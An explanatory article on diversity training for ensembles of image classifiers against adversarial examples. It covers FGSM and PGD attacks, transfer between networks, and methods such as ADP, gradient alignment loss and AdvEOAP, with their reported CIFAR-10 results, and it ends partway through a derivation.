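# Training ensembles of image classifiers to resist adversarial inputs through diversity: methods, evidence and training cost

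## Why can one altered image fool several networks at once?

Neural networks trained separately to classify images tend to make mistakes on the same altered images, even when they have different random starting points or designs. Diversity training is a family of methods meant to reduce this overlap. It trains several networks together, as an ensemble, and penalises them for resembling one another, in the hope that an image altered to fool one network will not fool the others.

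An *adversarial example* is an input with a small perturbation chosen to make a classifier give a wrong label. The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. Most experiments on these ensembles use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". The usual budget there is 8/255, or about 0.03. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image by up to this amount, and people seldom notice the result.

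### Attacks that follow the gradient

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. An attacker leaves the parameters fixed and changes the image's pixels to raise the loss. The *input gradient*, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, shows which way to change each pixel and how steeply the loss responds. A *fooling direction* is a direction in which changing the input raises the loss. If we approximate the loss as linear near the image, it is the direction of the input gradient.

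Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here L is the loss, θ the parameters, x the image and y its correct label. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, so every pixel value moves by the full budget ε. These tiny changes do so much damage because they add up over many pixel values. In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the score by εmn, which is about 96m for a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255. A random pattern of pluses and minuses of the same strength mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the score by less than 2m if the weights are of similar size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the one-step attack with a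 large budget of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Real networks curve, so a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

S is the set of perturbations within the budget, α is the step size, and Π clips any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started from a random point inside the budget and, on CIFAR-10, used steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. They restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. This suggests, but does not prove, that gradient attacks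 will rarely find a perturbation with a much higher loss, and the finding helped make PGD the standard test.

Both attacks need the network's parameters. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full access to the parameters of the defended ensemble. An attacker without that access can use a *black-box transfer attack*, which involves training a substitute model, computing adversarial examples on it, and using them on the target. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, assume a black-box attacker who knows the training data and the target's architecture and lacks only the parameters.

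How well an attack transfers depends a good deal on the substitute network used to compute it. Mądry and colleagues attacked a wide CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacks made against the network itself). Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%. Seven steps of white-box projected gradient descent (PGD) cut this to 50.0%. The same attack computed on an independent copy, trained the same way, cut it to 64.2%, while examples computed on a copy without adversarial training cut it only to 86.0%.

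### What separately trained networks share

An adversarial example *transfers* when it is made for one network but also fools another. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported transfer between networks with different numbers of layers or initial weights, and even between networks that shared no training images. Overfitting to a particular training set therefore cannot fully explain transfer.

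Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained for one task all come to resemble the linear classifier that fits the same data, so that their fooling directions line up. For classifiers that really are linear, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the exact damage. Suppose an attacker perturbs an image by a total length η (Euclidean distance, not a limit per pixel) in the worst direction for a classifier with weights ŵ. Another classifier, with weights w, then loses

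$$\eta\,\lVert w\rVert \cos(w,\hat w)$$

from its margin, the score in favour of the correct label. If the two weight vectors point the same way, the attack transfers in full; at right angles it does nothing. Deep networks are only roughly linear, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured more bending along the FGSM direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the linear account predicts. The cosine formula is still a good guide to very small perturbations. It leaves open why two networks with thousands of directions to choose from should pick similar ones.

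The most influential explanation, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), is that the networks rely on the same *non-robust features* of the data. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, f is useful for predicting the label if y·f(x) is positive on average, where x is an image and y is its label. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation of each image. A non-robust feature is useful but loses its link with the label under attack, and it may be a faint pattern that people do not notice. Ordinary training favours any feature that predicts the label, visible or not, so two networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same non-robust features. A perturbation that reverses one of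 these shared features then misleads both networks.

In the main experiment behind this account, the team took CIFAR-10 training images, perturbed each so that an ordinary network misclassified it, and relabelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A fresh network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when each class was always changed to the same other class. Guessing gives 10%, and training on the original data gives 95.3%. In the 43.7% version, relying on the visible content of the training images would lead to wrong answers on the test images, so the network must have learned something real from the perturbations. The team also trained five architectures on this kind of data. Those that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial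 examples, which ties transfer to shared features fairly directly.

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples work this way, and later work has measured the exceptions. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10. They then measured how far each successful attack shifted the average output of four copies retrained from other random seeds. At a perturbation limit of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks shifted that average by less than a tenth of the typical distance between clean images of the two classes, so these attacks exploited quirks of one network. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%. An ensemble would therefore have many such quirks to average out at 1/255 but almost none at 8/255, the standard limit.

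Researchers have not agreed on the mechanism, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) note. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features draw on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Either explanation is compatible with different networks sharing weaknesses.

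How readily adversarial examples transfer between networks also varies. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found weak transfer between ordinary classifiers and stronger transfer among adversarially trained ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports the same pattern. Among detectors of faked faces, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended on the pairing of source and target, and that shared pretraining was associated with more transfer. A defence may therefore resist examples made on one substitute network only because that substitute was a poor match for it.

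### The case for diversity, in numbers

An ensemble sends the same image to each of its *members* and combines their answers. In a majority vote, each member names one label. More often, as in *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the ensemble averages the probabilities that the members assign to each label and picks the label with the highest average. The two rules can disagree. Suppose two members give the correct label a probability of 0.55 and a third gives a wrong label 0.95. A vote picks the correct label by two to one, but averaging gives that label a probability of only 0.38, and the ensemble errs. Since fooled networks tend to be confident, calculations that assume a vote overstate the accuracy of an ensemble that averages.

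The calculation that makes ensembles attractive runs as follows. Let an attack fool each member with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A vote of three fails when the attack fools at least two:

$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 = 0.216$$

With five members the figure is 0.163, and it keeps falling. Hsu and colleagues prove a general version for members of a *Rashomon set*, the collection of models that perform almost equally well on the same data. If k members (k odd) fail independently, each with probability at most p, and p is below one half, then

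$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong}) \le \big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^k$$

At p = 0.3 the quantity in brackets is about 0.917. The bound is loose for three members, at 0.77, but it shrinks exponentially as members are added and is about 0.012 for 51.

Their companion theorem allows failures to be correlated, with a correlation of at most ρ between any two members. The share of members that the attack fools then varies from image to image with a variance of at most

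$$v = p(1-p)\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big)$$

and the chance of a wrong vote obeys

$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong}) \le \frac{v}{v + \left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2}$$

Adding members shrinks only the second term of v, the one divided by k, so the bound levels off above zero. At p = 0.3, it levels off near 0.34 for a correlation of 0.1 and near 0.72 for a correlation of 0.5. These are upper limits on the failure rate, and the true rate may be far lower, but a shared weakness can also set a lower limit. Suppose that every member fails on the same 20% of images, and that on the rest each member fails independently with probability 0.125. Each member then fails on 30% of images overall. A vote of three fails on 23.4% of images and a vote of five on 21.3%, and adding more members cannot bring the rate below 20%.

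Both theorems also require p to be below one half, and a strong attack can push it well above that. If each member fails with probability 0.7, a majority vote of three fails with probability 0.784 and a vote of five with probability 0.837, so adding members makes the ensemble more likely to fail even when their failures are independent.

A more serious problem is that the attacker chooses the input. It is reasonable to assume that members fail independently when the cause is an accident unrelated to their weaknesses, such as a smudge on the lens. But an attacker searches for a perturbation that makes the members fail together, and needs only one. If any single perturbation has the 0.216 chance of beating a vote of three, an attacker who can try ten unrelated ones and keep whichever works will succeed with probability 1 − 0.784¹⁰, or about 0.91. An attacker with access to gradients can avoid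 guessing by differentiating the ensemble's combined loss and changing the image to increase it, which takes one gradient computation per member. Attacking a single member may even be enough. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked just one of twelve ordinary MNIST networks, at the large budget of 0.25, the whole ensemble misclassified 87.9% of the images.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may aim at several models at once, but reply that such attacks take a lot of computation and that a perturbation which fools many diverse models may not exist. Their main experiments use small decision trees, which have no gradient to follow, so the argument about computation applies poorly to convolutional networks. The argument that a shared perturbation may not exist is more applicable, and diversity training depends on it. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot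 and colleagues (2017) estimated that adversarial examples span a connected region of about 25 dimensions, and that regions of higher dimension are more likely to intersect. Kariyappa and Qureshi reason that an attack on an ensemble must land where the members' regions overlap, and that training can shrink this overlap.

### What a designer can make different

One option is to make the members' *predictions* differ, for instance by training them to spread their probability differently over the wrong labels. Some disagreement is necessary. Hsu and colleagues show that two models' error rates on a set of attacked images can differ by at most the share of those images on which the models disagree. But the members have to disagree on attacked images, and those that disagree on clean ones may still be fooled by the same perturbation.

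Kariyappa and Qureshi instead target the fooling directions, using a penalty that grows when the members' input gradients point the same way. The cosine formula for linear classifiers shows why this could work. But the gradient only describes how a network behaves very close to an image, and PGD can move the image further than that.

Yang and colleagues try to keep ensemble members from learning the same weaknesses. They construct images that expose the non-robust features one member relies on, then train the other members to classify those images correctly. Each member may keep non-robust features, which help accuracy on clean images, as long as the others rely on different ones. They argue that penalties on predictions or gradients are poorly matched to the vulnerabilities that members share.

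## How can members be trained to predict differently without losing accuracy?

A *diversity penalty* is a term in the training loss that grows as members become more alike in some chosen respect. The most direct kind compares their predictions, which are lists of probabilities, one for each label, that add up to 1. But good classifiers mostly agree because they are mostly right, so penalizing all agreement will push some members towards wrong answers.

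### Why disagreement costs accuracy

Older ensemble methods pay this price willingly. A random forest gives each decision tree only part of the data. Every tree gets worse, but the trees make different mistakes, and averaging removes many of them. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether the same bargain pays for neural networks. They start from an identity:

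$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average member loss} - \text{diversity}$$

Diversity here is the members' average loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction. It is zero when all members predict the same thing and positive otherwise. Raising diversity lowers the ensemble's loss only if the members' average loss rises by less than diversity does.

The team trained 574 ensembles of three or four networks each, using four measures of diversity. Rewarding diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, such as the eight-layer ResNet-8. It harmed 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks, such as ResNet-18, and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an ensemble of three ordinary ResNet-18s had a *clean accuracy* (the share of unaltered images classified correctly) of 71.49%. With the strongest reward for diversity,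 clean accuracy fell to 70.16%.

Abe and colleagues trace the harm to predictions that are both confident and correct. Suppose three members each give the correct label a probability of 0.99. They can differ noticeably only if at least one lowers its probability. If one drops to 0.70, the average falls to 0.89 and the ensemble's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.11. Most predictions of large networks are confident and correct, while small networks make more of the errors that diversity can reduce. Training cannot confine the disagreement to images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, because those images are not known in advance. An ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which diversity training produced the most disagreement.

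Measured diversity can also increase without improving the ensemble's predictions. If several networks predict a number, adding 5 to one network's outputs and subtracting 5 from another's makes them look more diverse but leaves their average unchanged. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) attributes the poor results of jointly trained ensembles to this kind of inflated diversity, and reports that members trained independently generally do better.

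### Spreading out only the wrong labels

Adaptive diversity promoting training (ADP) tries to avoid losing accuracy by leaving out the correct label when it compares members' predictions. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, first considered a standard measure of disagreement, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is highest when each member is certain of a different label. They show that the resulting training problem has no solution in which all probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, because every member would have to give the correct label less probability than the members' average, which is impossible. The reward for disagreement can also outweigh the loss for misclassification, so a wrong prediction gets a low total loss.

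ADP compares only the probabilities that members give to the wrong labels, so all members can still rank the correct label first. The idea is that members that favour different wrong labels should be harder to fool together, because any wrong answer an attacker causes must be one of those labels.

To measure diversity on one training image, ADP removes the correct label's probability from each member's prediction and scales the remaining vector to length 1. It then computes the determinant of the matrix of cosines between these vectors. The determinant equals the squared volume of the parallelepiped that the vectors span, so it is 1 if they are all at right angles and 0 if any two coincide.

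Take three members and ten classes. Each member gives the correct label 0.7 and divides the remaining 0.3 over three wrong labels of its own, at 0.1 each. No two members share a wrong label, so every cosine between different members is 0 and the determinant is 1. Now take two members that each spread their leftover probability evenly over five wrong labels, four of them shared. The cosine is 4/5, and

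$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

With three members and a cosine of 0.8 between each pair, the determinant drops to 0.104.

The full training loss for an image with correct label y is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log F^k_y \;-\; \alpha\,H(\bar F)\;-\;\beta\,\log\det(M^\top M)$$

K is the number of members, F^k_y is the probability member k assigns to the correct label, and the columns of M are the scaled wrong-label vectors. H, the entropy of the averaged prediction F̄, is high when that prediction spreads over many labels. The weights α and β set the strength of the two rewards.

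Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the determinant cannot work without the entropy term. Scaling each vector to length 1 removes all information about how much probability the wrong labels hold, so wrong-label probabilities of 0.1 and 0.0001 give the same determinant if their pattern is the same. With α = 0, training can therefore reach a high determinant and still shrink the wrong-label probabilities towards zero. The optimum for every member is a probability of 1 on the correct label, as it would be with no diversity term.

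The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong labels. With L classes, the optimal probability p for the correct label satisfies

$$\frac{1}{p} = \frac{\alpha}{K}\log\frac{p\,(L-1)}{1-p}$$

For three members and ten classes, p = 0.7 corresponds to α ≈ 1.41. The term also makes the averaged prediction uniform over the wrong labels, while the determinant controls which member supplies which part of it. In the example above, the average gives each of the nine wrong labels a probability of 0.033, so both terms reach their best values together. They can do so exactly whenever the wrong labels divide evenly among the members.

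Any such division is equally good, and it may differ from image to image, hence "adaptive". A member's wrong labels might be car, frog and ship for one photograph of a dog, and plane, truck and cat for the next. This avoids imposing an artificial relationship between classes, but it also means that a member's wrong labels need not be the ones an attack would push it towards. The theorems treat each training image separately, assume networks that can produce any output, and do not cover predictions on perturbed images.

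### The results reported in 2019

Pang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20 networks, a small 20-layer design, with α = 2 and β = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the members' individual error rates rose from 8.3–8.7% to 9.3–9.9%, but the ensemble's error fell from 6.78% to 6.56%, a difference of 22 images in 10,000. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) with ten runs of each method, and found average errors of 6.94% without ADP and 6.85% with it. ADP preserved clean accuracy at this scale, but any improvement was tiny. Abe and colleagues did not test ADP on large networks, and list it among the methods whose benefits researchers have shown only on small ones.

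The gains under white-box attack were much larger. The table gives *robust accuracy*, the percentage of attacked CIFAR-10 images that the ensemble still classified correctly. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small total change that causes an error, with no fixed limit on its size. A larger c puts more weight on causing the error.

| Attack | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
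|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 36.5 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 23.4 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 6.6 | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, c = 0.01 | 45.2 | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner, c = 0.1 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 25.6 |

These attacks were mild by later standards. The largest budget, ε = 0.02, is about two thirds of the usual 8/255. PGD took ten steps of ε/10 each, so no pixel could move further than ε from its random starting point, and a pixel that started at the wrong edge of the allowed range could at best return to its original value. At ε = 0.01, starting the same ten steps from the unaltered image reduced the ordinary ensemble's accuracy to 18.5%, compared with 23.4% from a random start.

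A bigger doubt comes from the middle column, where the entropy term alone accounts for 20.2 of the 23.8 points gained under PGD at ε = 0.02. Pang and colleagues point out that this term alone makes the members much more diverse than those of an ordinary ensemble, since it leaves them free to differ, so its effect can't be cleanly separated from that of diversity. However, they also prove that its optimum resembles label smoothing, which can make a network look robust when it is not. This common technique trains a single network towards, say, 0.9 for the correct label instead of 1 and shares the rest among the other labels.

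Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained one large network on CIFAR-10 with very strong label smoothing and no other defence. At ε = 8/255, it kept 74.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.2% for an adversarially trained network. Under an attack that restarted 20 times from deliberately varied points, the smoothed network's accuracy fell to 0.15%, while the adversarially trained network's fell only to 49.1%. The smoothed network's result under PGD reflects *gradient masking*, in which the gradients point the attack in unhelpful directions and measured robustness exceeds real robustness.

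Fu and colleagues found that the effect became marked once the smoothing factor passed 0.3. By the formula above, the optimum for ADP with α = 2 and three members gives the correct label a probability of about 0.59, which corresponds to a smoothing factor of about 0.46. With five members and the same α, the probability is about 0.75 and the factor only about 0.27. ADP's advantage also shrank with five members. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, it raised accuracy from 37.4% to 44.2%, so the five-member ADP ensemble did worse than the three-member one (48.4%). We would expect this if smoothing produced much of the measured gain, but this is only one comparison, and the five-member ensemble may also have done worse because nine wrong labels do not divide evenly among five members.

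In the Carlini–Wagner rows, by contrast, the entropy term contributed 0.4 points at c = 0.1 and the determinant 6.4, so the determinant does seem to have had an effect that smoothing does not. Later, stronger attacks still removed nearly all of ADP's robustness.

Gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, ADP raised accuracy by 6.6 points, from 11.7% to 18.3%, compared with 25 points on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues' explanation is that three members must divide 99 wrong labels, so each spreads its leftover probability over 33. If the correct label gets 0.7, each of those wrong labels gets about 0.009, rather than the 0.1 it would get on CIFAR-10, and values this small may be hard to shape in training. Pang and colleagues suggest making predictions softer during training, or adding members so that each has fewer wrong labels to cover, but left both ideas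 to future work.

### Different predictions can share a weakness

Dabouei and colleagues object that ADP diversifies the members' predictions but not their input gradients. Suppose one member gives an image 0.7 for "frog" and 0.3 for "cat", and another gives 0.7 for "frog" and 0.3 for "truck". Their wrong-label vectors are at right angles, so the determinant is 1. Changing the pixels in a single direction may still lower "frog" and raise "deer" in both members. The ADP loss has no term for the input gradients, so it does not discourage this, and a white-box attacker can find the direction by following the gradient of the averaged prediction.

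The original measurements are not disputed. When Dabouei and colleagues reran ADP under the same PGD settings at ε = 0.02, it reached 31.6% accuracy, against 7.5% for an ordinary ensemble. But on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, ADP did about as well as the ordinary ensemble. Random noise is a poor stand-in for an attacker, since a defence could resist one without resisting the other. However, misleading gradients cannot affect results on random noise, so if ADP had really moved the members' errors further from each image, it should have shown some benefit there.

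*Adversarial Ensemble Training by Jointly Learning Label Dependencies and Member Models* (Wang and Liu, 2022) provides more direct evidence from a method that rewards both kinds of difference. The method replaces each image's hard label with learned probabilities that reflect which classes resemble it, so a handwritten 0 might get some probability of being a 9. It rewards members for assigning different probabilities to the wrong labels and separately penalises them for having similar input gradients. Wang and Liu tested it with three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, using black-box transfer attacks from a substitute ensemble.

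Under PGD at ε = 0.03, the ensemble kept 60.6% accuracy both with neither diversity term and with the output term alone. With a strong gradient term and a weak output term it kept 75.0%, and strengthening the output term raised this to 77.3%. Varying the outputs added about two points when the gradients already differed, but nothing on its own. These soft labels come from a learned model, so the result may not carry over exactly to ADP, but it fits the objection well.

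### What diversity contributes under attack

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, give a formula linking diversity to the ensemble's loss under attack, which neither side of this argument had. The natural definition of diversity under attack is the members' average worst-case loss minus the ensemble's worst-case loss. They prove that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for two networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They therefore treat each network as linear near the image, as many gradient-based defences do.

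Take a model with a single numerical output f, a target y and the squared loss. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the worst-case loss of the linear approximation is

$$\big(|f-y| + \varepsilon\lVert\nabla f\rVert_1\big)^2$$

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries. Writing this out for each member and for the ensemble, and subtracting, gives

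$$\text{ensemble} = \text{average member} - D_{\text{pred}} - D_{\text{cross}} - D_{\text{grad}}$$

with

$$D_{\text{pred}} = \tfrac1K\sum_k (f_k-\bar f)^2$$

$$D_{\text{cross}} = 2\varepsilon\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_k |f_k-y|\,\lVert\nabla f_k\rVert_1 - |\bar f-y|\,\lVert\nabla\bar f\rVert_1\Big)$$

$$D_{\text{grad}} = \varepsilon^2\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_k\lVert\nabla f_k\rVert_1^2 - \lVert\nabla\bar f\rVert_1^2\Big)$$

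Prediction diversity is the spread of the members' outputs. Gradient diversity is large when the members' gradients cancel in the average, and cross diversity combines gradient sizes with errors. The explicit factors give the gradient terms more weight as the budget grows, but leave the weight of prediction diversity unchanged.

Suppose two members both output 0.9 where the target is 1, each with a gradient of total size 20, and let ε = 0.03. Each has a worst-case loss of (0.1 + 0.6)² = 0.49. If their gradients are identical, the ensemble's loss is also 0.49. If the gradients cancel at half the pixels, so that the averaged gradient has size 10, the ensemble's loss falls to (0.1 + 0.3)² = 0.16. Gradient diversity accounts for 0.27 of this 0.33 reduction, and cross diversity for the other 0.06. Prediction diversity is zero because the two outputs are equal.

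This partly supports Dabouei and colleagues, since differences in output at the clean image contribute only modestly once the budget is large. In tests with up to twelve very small networks separating two CIFAR-10 classes at a budget of 8/255, the gradient and cross terms were generally larger than prediction diversity. But Guo and colleagues also criticise methods that use only the angle between gradients, because the gradients' lengths matter too. They construct two pairs of linear models with the same cosine and the same average worst-case loss, yet one ensemble has a worst-case loss of 8 and the other about 7.2.

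As with the identity that Abe and colleagues use, raising the diversity terms helps only if the average member does not get worse. The linear approximation also becomes less accurate as the budget grows, which is when the formula gives the gradient terms the most weight.

### Making members fail towards different labels

For the cross-entropy loss that classifiers normally use, the corresponding formula has a gradient term and a cross term. The cross term compares the ensemble's probabilities on its own adversarial example with each member's probabilities on that member's. Guo and colleagues conclude that training should diversify predictions on *attacked* images, where ADP works on clean ones. Their method, AdvEOAP, does the following for each batch of training images:

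1. It runs ten-step PGD against each member separately, producing one adversarial example per member.
2. It records each member's prediction on its own adversarial example and removes the correct label.
3. It rewards these wrong-label vectors for being at right angles, using a determinant and an entropy term like ADP's.
4. It updates the members to lower their losses on the adversarial examples, minus this reward.

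The reward is meant to make members fail in different ways. Suppose an attack fools all three members of an ensemble, and each assigns a probability of 0.3 to the correct label, 0.6 to a different wrong label, and the remaining 0.1 across the other labels. On average, the correct label gets 0.3 and each of the three wrong labels gets only a little over 0.2, so the ensemble is right although every member is wrong. If all three had assigned 0.6 to the same wrong label, the ensemble would have chosen that label. In tests with eight members on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the reward did make attacked members predict a wider range of wrong labels.

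On CIFAR-10, the team trained eight ResNet-20s and attacked them at ε = 0.03, about the usual perturbation limit. Under 20-step PGD, AdvEOAP kept 53.0% accuracy, AdvADP, which combines ADP with adversarial training, kept 46.8%, and ADP alone kept 0.0%. Under AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, AdvEOAP kept 47.9%, AdvADP kept 42.2%, and the six other ensemble methods in the comparison kept between 0% and 32.6%. Five further attacks, most of them designed to get round misleading gradients, left AdvEOAP with 42.0% to 53.4% and AdvADP with 40.8% to 53.4%. AdvEOAP's robustness therefore does not appear to come from gradient masking, whereas ADP's largely did.

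The diversity reward seems to add only a little to AdvEOAP's robustness. Guo and colleagues also trained the ensemble without the reward, leaving only adversarial training of the eight members. Under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, accuracy was 50.8% without the reward and 52.0% with it. This 1.2-point difference is probably real, because it is several times the variation between runs.

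AdvADP kept 44.2% accuracy under the same attack, and AdvEOAP beats that by 6.6 points even without a diversity reward. Most of AdvEOAP's lead over AdvADP must therefore come from some other difference in training, or from harm that ADP's clean-image terms do when combined with adversarial training. The published experiments do not separate these two explanations.

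## How can members be given different fooling directions?

Kariyappa and Qureshi introduced the *gradient alignment loss* (GAL) in 2019. It penalizes aligned input gradients, so it acts directly on the members' fooling directions, which penalties on predictions do not control.

### Penalising aligned gradients

Write g_a and g_b for the input gradients of members a and b at one image. The cosine of the angle between them is

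$$\cos(g_a,g_b)=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

A small step along g_a also raises b's loss if the cosine is positive, lowers it if the cosine is negative, and leaves it unchanged to first order if the cosine is zero.

An ensemble has one cosine for every pair of members. Kariyappa and Qureshi start from the largest of them, which they call the *coherence* of the ensemble. A maximum is awkward to train on because it is not smooth, so they replace it with a smooth approximation, the log-sum-exp:

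$$\mathrm{GAL}=\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(g_a,g_b)\big)$$

Three members form three pairs. If their gradients are identical, every cosine is 1 and the loss is log(3e) = 2.10. If the gradients are at right angles, the loss is log 3 = 1.10. If they lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart, every cosine is −0.5 and the loss is 0.60.

Log-sum-exp only loosely approximates the maximum here, because cosines range only from -1 to 1. GAL therefore corrects all pairs at once, and the more aligned ones somewhat more strongly. If the three cosines are 0.8, 0 and 0, training on the maximum would correct only the aligned pair, while GAL gives that pair about 53% of the total correction and splits the rest evenly between the other two.

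The full training loss is the members' average classification loss plus λ times the gradient alignment loss (GAL). Kariyappa and Qureshi used λ = 0.5. A larger λ makes the members' gradients differ more but lowers accuracy on clean images.

ReLU, the usual activation function, prevents this training from working properly. Its output and slope are both zero for any negative input, so the input gradients contain many zeros. Many products in the cosine are then zero too, and no learning signal passes back through them. Kariyappa and Qureshi switched to leaky ReLU, which keeps a non-zero slope for negative inputs. They also added copies of the training images with noise (standard deviation about 0.045 on CIFAR-10), so that the gradients would differ around each image as well as at the image itself.

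### How GAL did against transferred attacks

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested ensembles of five members against black-box transfer attacks. The attacker trained a substitute ensemble of the same size and architectures, then attacked it with FGSM and four variants, three of which take many steps. The table gives each ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack that lowered it most. The mixed ensemble combined two small ResNets with three plain convolutional networks.

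| Five members | Training | Clean | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer convolutional | Ordinary | 85.1 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| | GAL | 82.4 | 35.0 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-20 | Ordinary | 88.9 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| | GAL | 84.0 | 50.0 | 11.7 |
| Mixed | Ordinary | 89.7 | 10.6 | 3.1 |
| | GAL | 88.2 | 42.4 | 7.1 |

At about the usual budget, GAL raised accuracy under attack by 26 to 41 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 4.9 points. At three times that budget, very little of the gain remained. The gain also depends a good deal on the attack. At ε = 0.03, the GAL-trained ResNet-20 ensemble kept 67.7% accuracy against an iterated form of FGSM, but 50.0% when momentum was added to the same attack.

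Some of the improvement may come from the noisy training images. Kariyappa and Qureshi describe the noise as part of diversity training and report no ensemble trained with the noise but without GAL, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the noise from that of GAL.

In these tests, GAL was more useful as a supplement to ensemble adversarial training, a simpler defence, than as a replacement for it. Ensemble adversarial training adds FGSM examples, computed once on a fixed pretrained network, to the training data. With five ResNet-20s, it had 65.9% accuracy under the worst attack at ε = 0.03 and 87.9% clean accuracy, both higher than GAL's. Adding GAL raised accuracy to 71.3% at ε = 0.03 and from 30.5% to 46.3% at ε = 0.09, but lowered clean accuracy to 84.7%.

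Kariyappa and Qureshi also checked whether the method shrinks the region that adversarial examples occupy, as intended. On the four-layer networks, they built sets of up to 64 mutually perpendicular perturbations, all aligned with the ensemble's gradient, and estimated how often these fool the ensemble. The GAL ensemble had fewer perpendicular fooling directions at all three budgets they tried. Its members' gradients were also less aligned, based on histograms of coherence.

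### How far apart can gradients point?

Two gradients can point in opposite directions. Three cannot all be opposite to one another, and the room for disagreement shrinks as members are added. To see this, scale each of N gradients to length 1 and call the results u₁ to u_N. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

$$0\le\Big\lVert\sum_i u_i\Big\rVert^2=N+N(N-1)\,\bar c$$

where c̄ is the average cosine over all pairs. Rearranging gives

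$$\bar c\ge-\frac{1}{N-1}$$

The limit is −0.5 for three members, −0.25 for five and −0.11 for ten. Coherence, the largest cosine, has the same limit because it cannot be smaller than the average. It reaches the limit only when all the cosines are equal and the gradients point to the corners of a regular simplex, such as a triangle for three members or a tetrahedron for four. This arrangement also minimises GAL, so the lowest GAL for three members is 0.60.

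Large ensembles can therefore do little better than right angles, and right angles give less protection than one might think. They do stop an attack on one member from spreading to another, to first order. But an attacker who knows all the gradients can add them together. If the unit gradients are orthogonal, their sum has length √N, and the cosine between the sum and each gradient is

$$\frac{u_i\cdot\sum_j u_j}{\big\lVert\sum_j u_j\big\rVert}=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}$$

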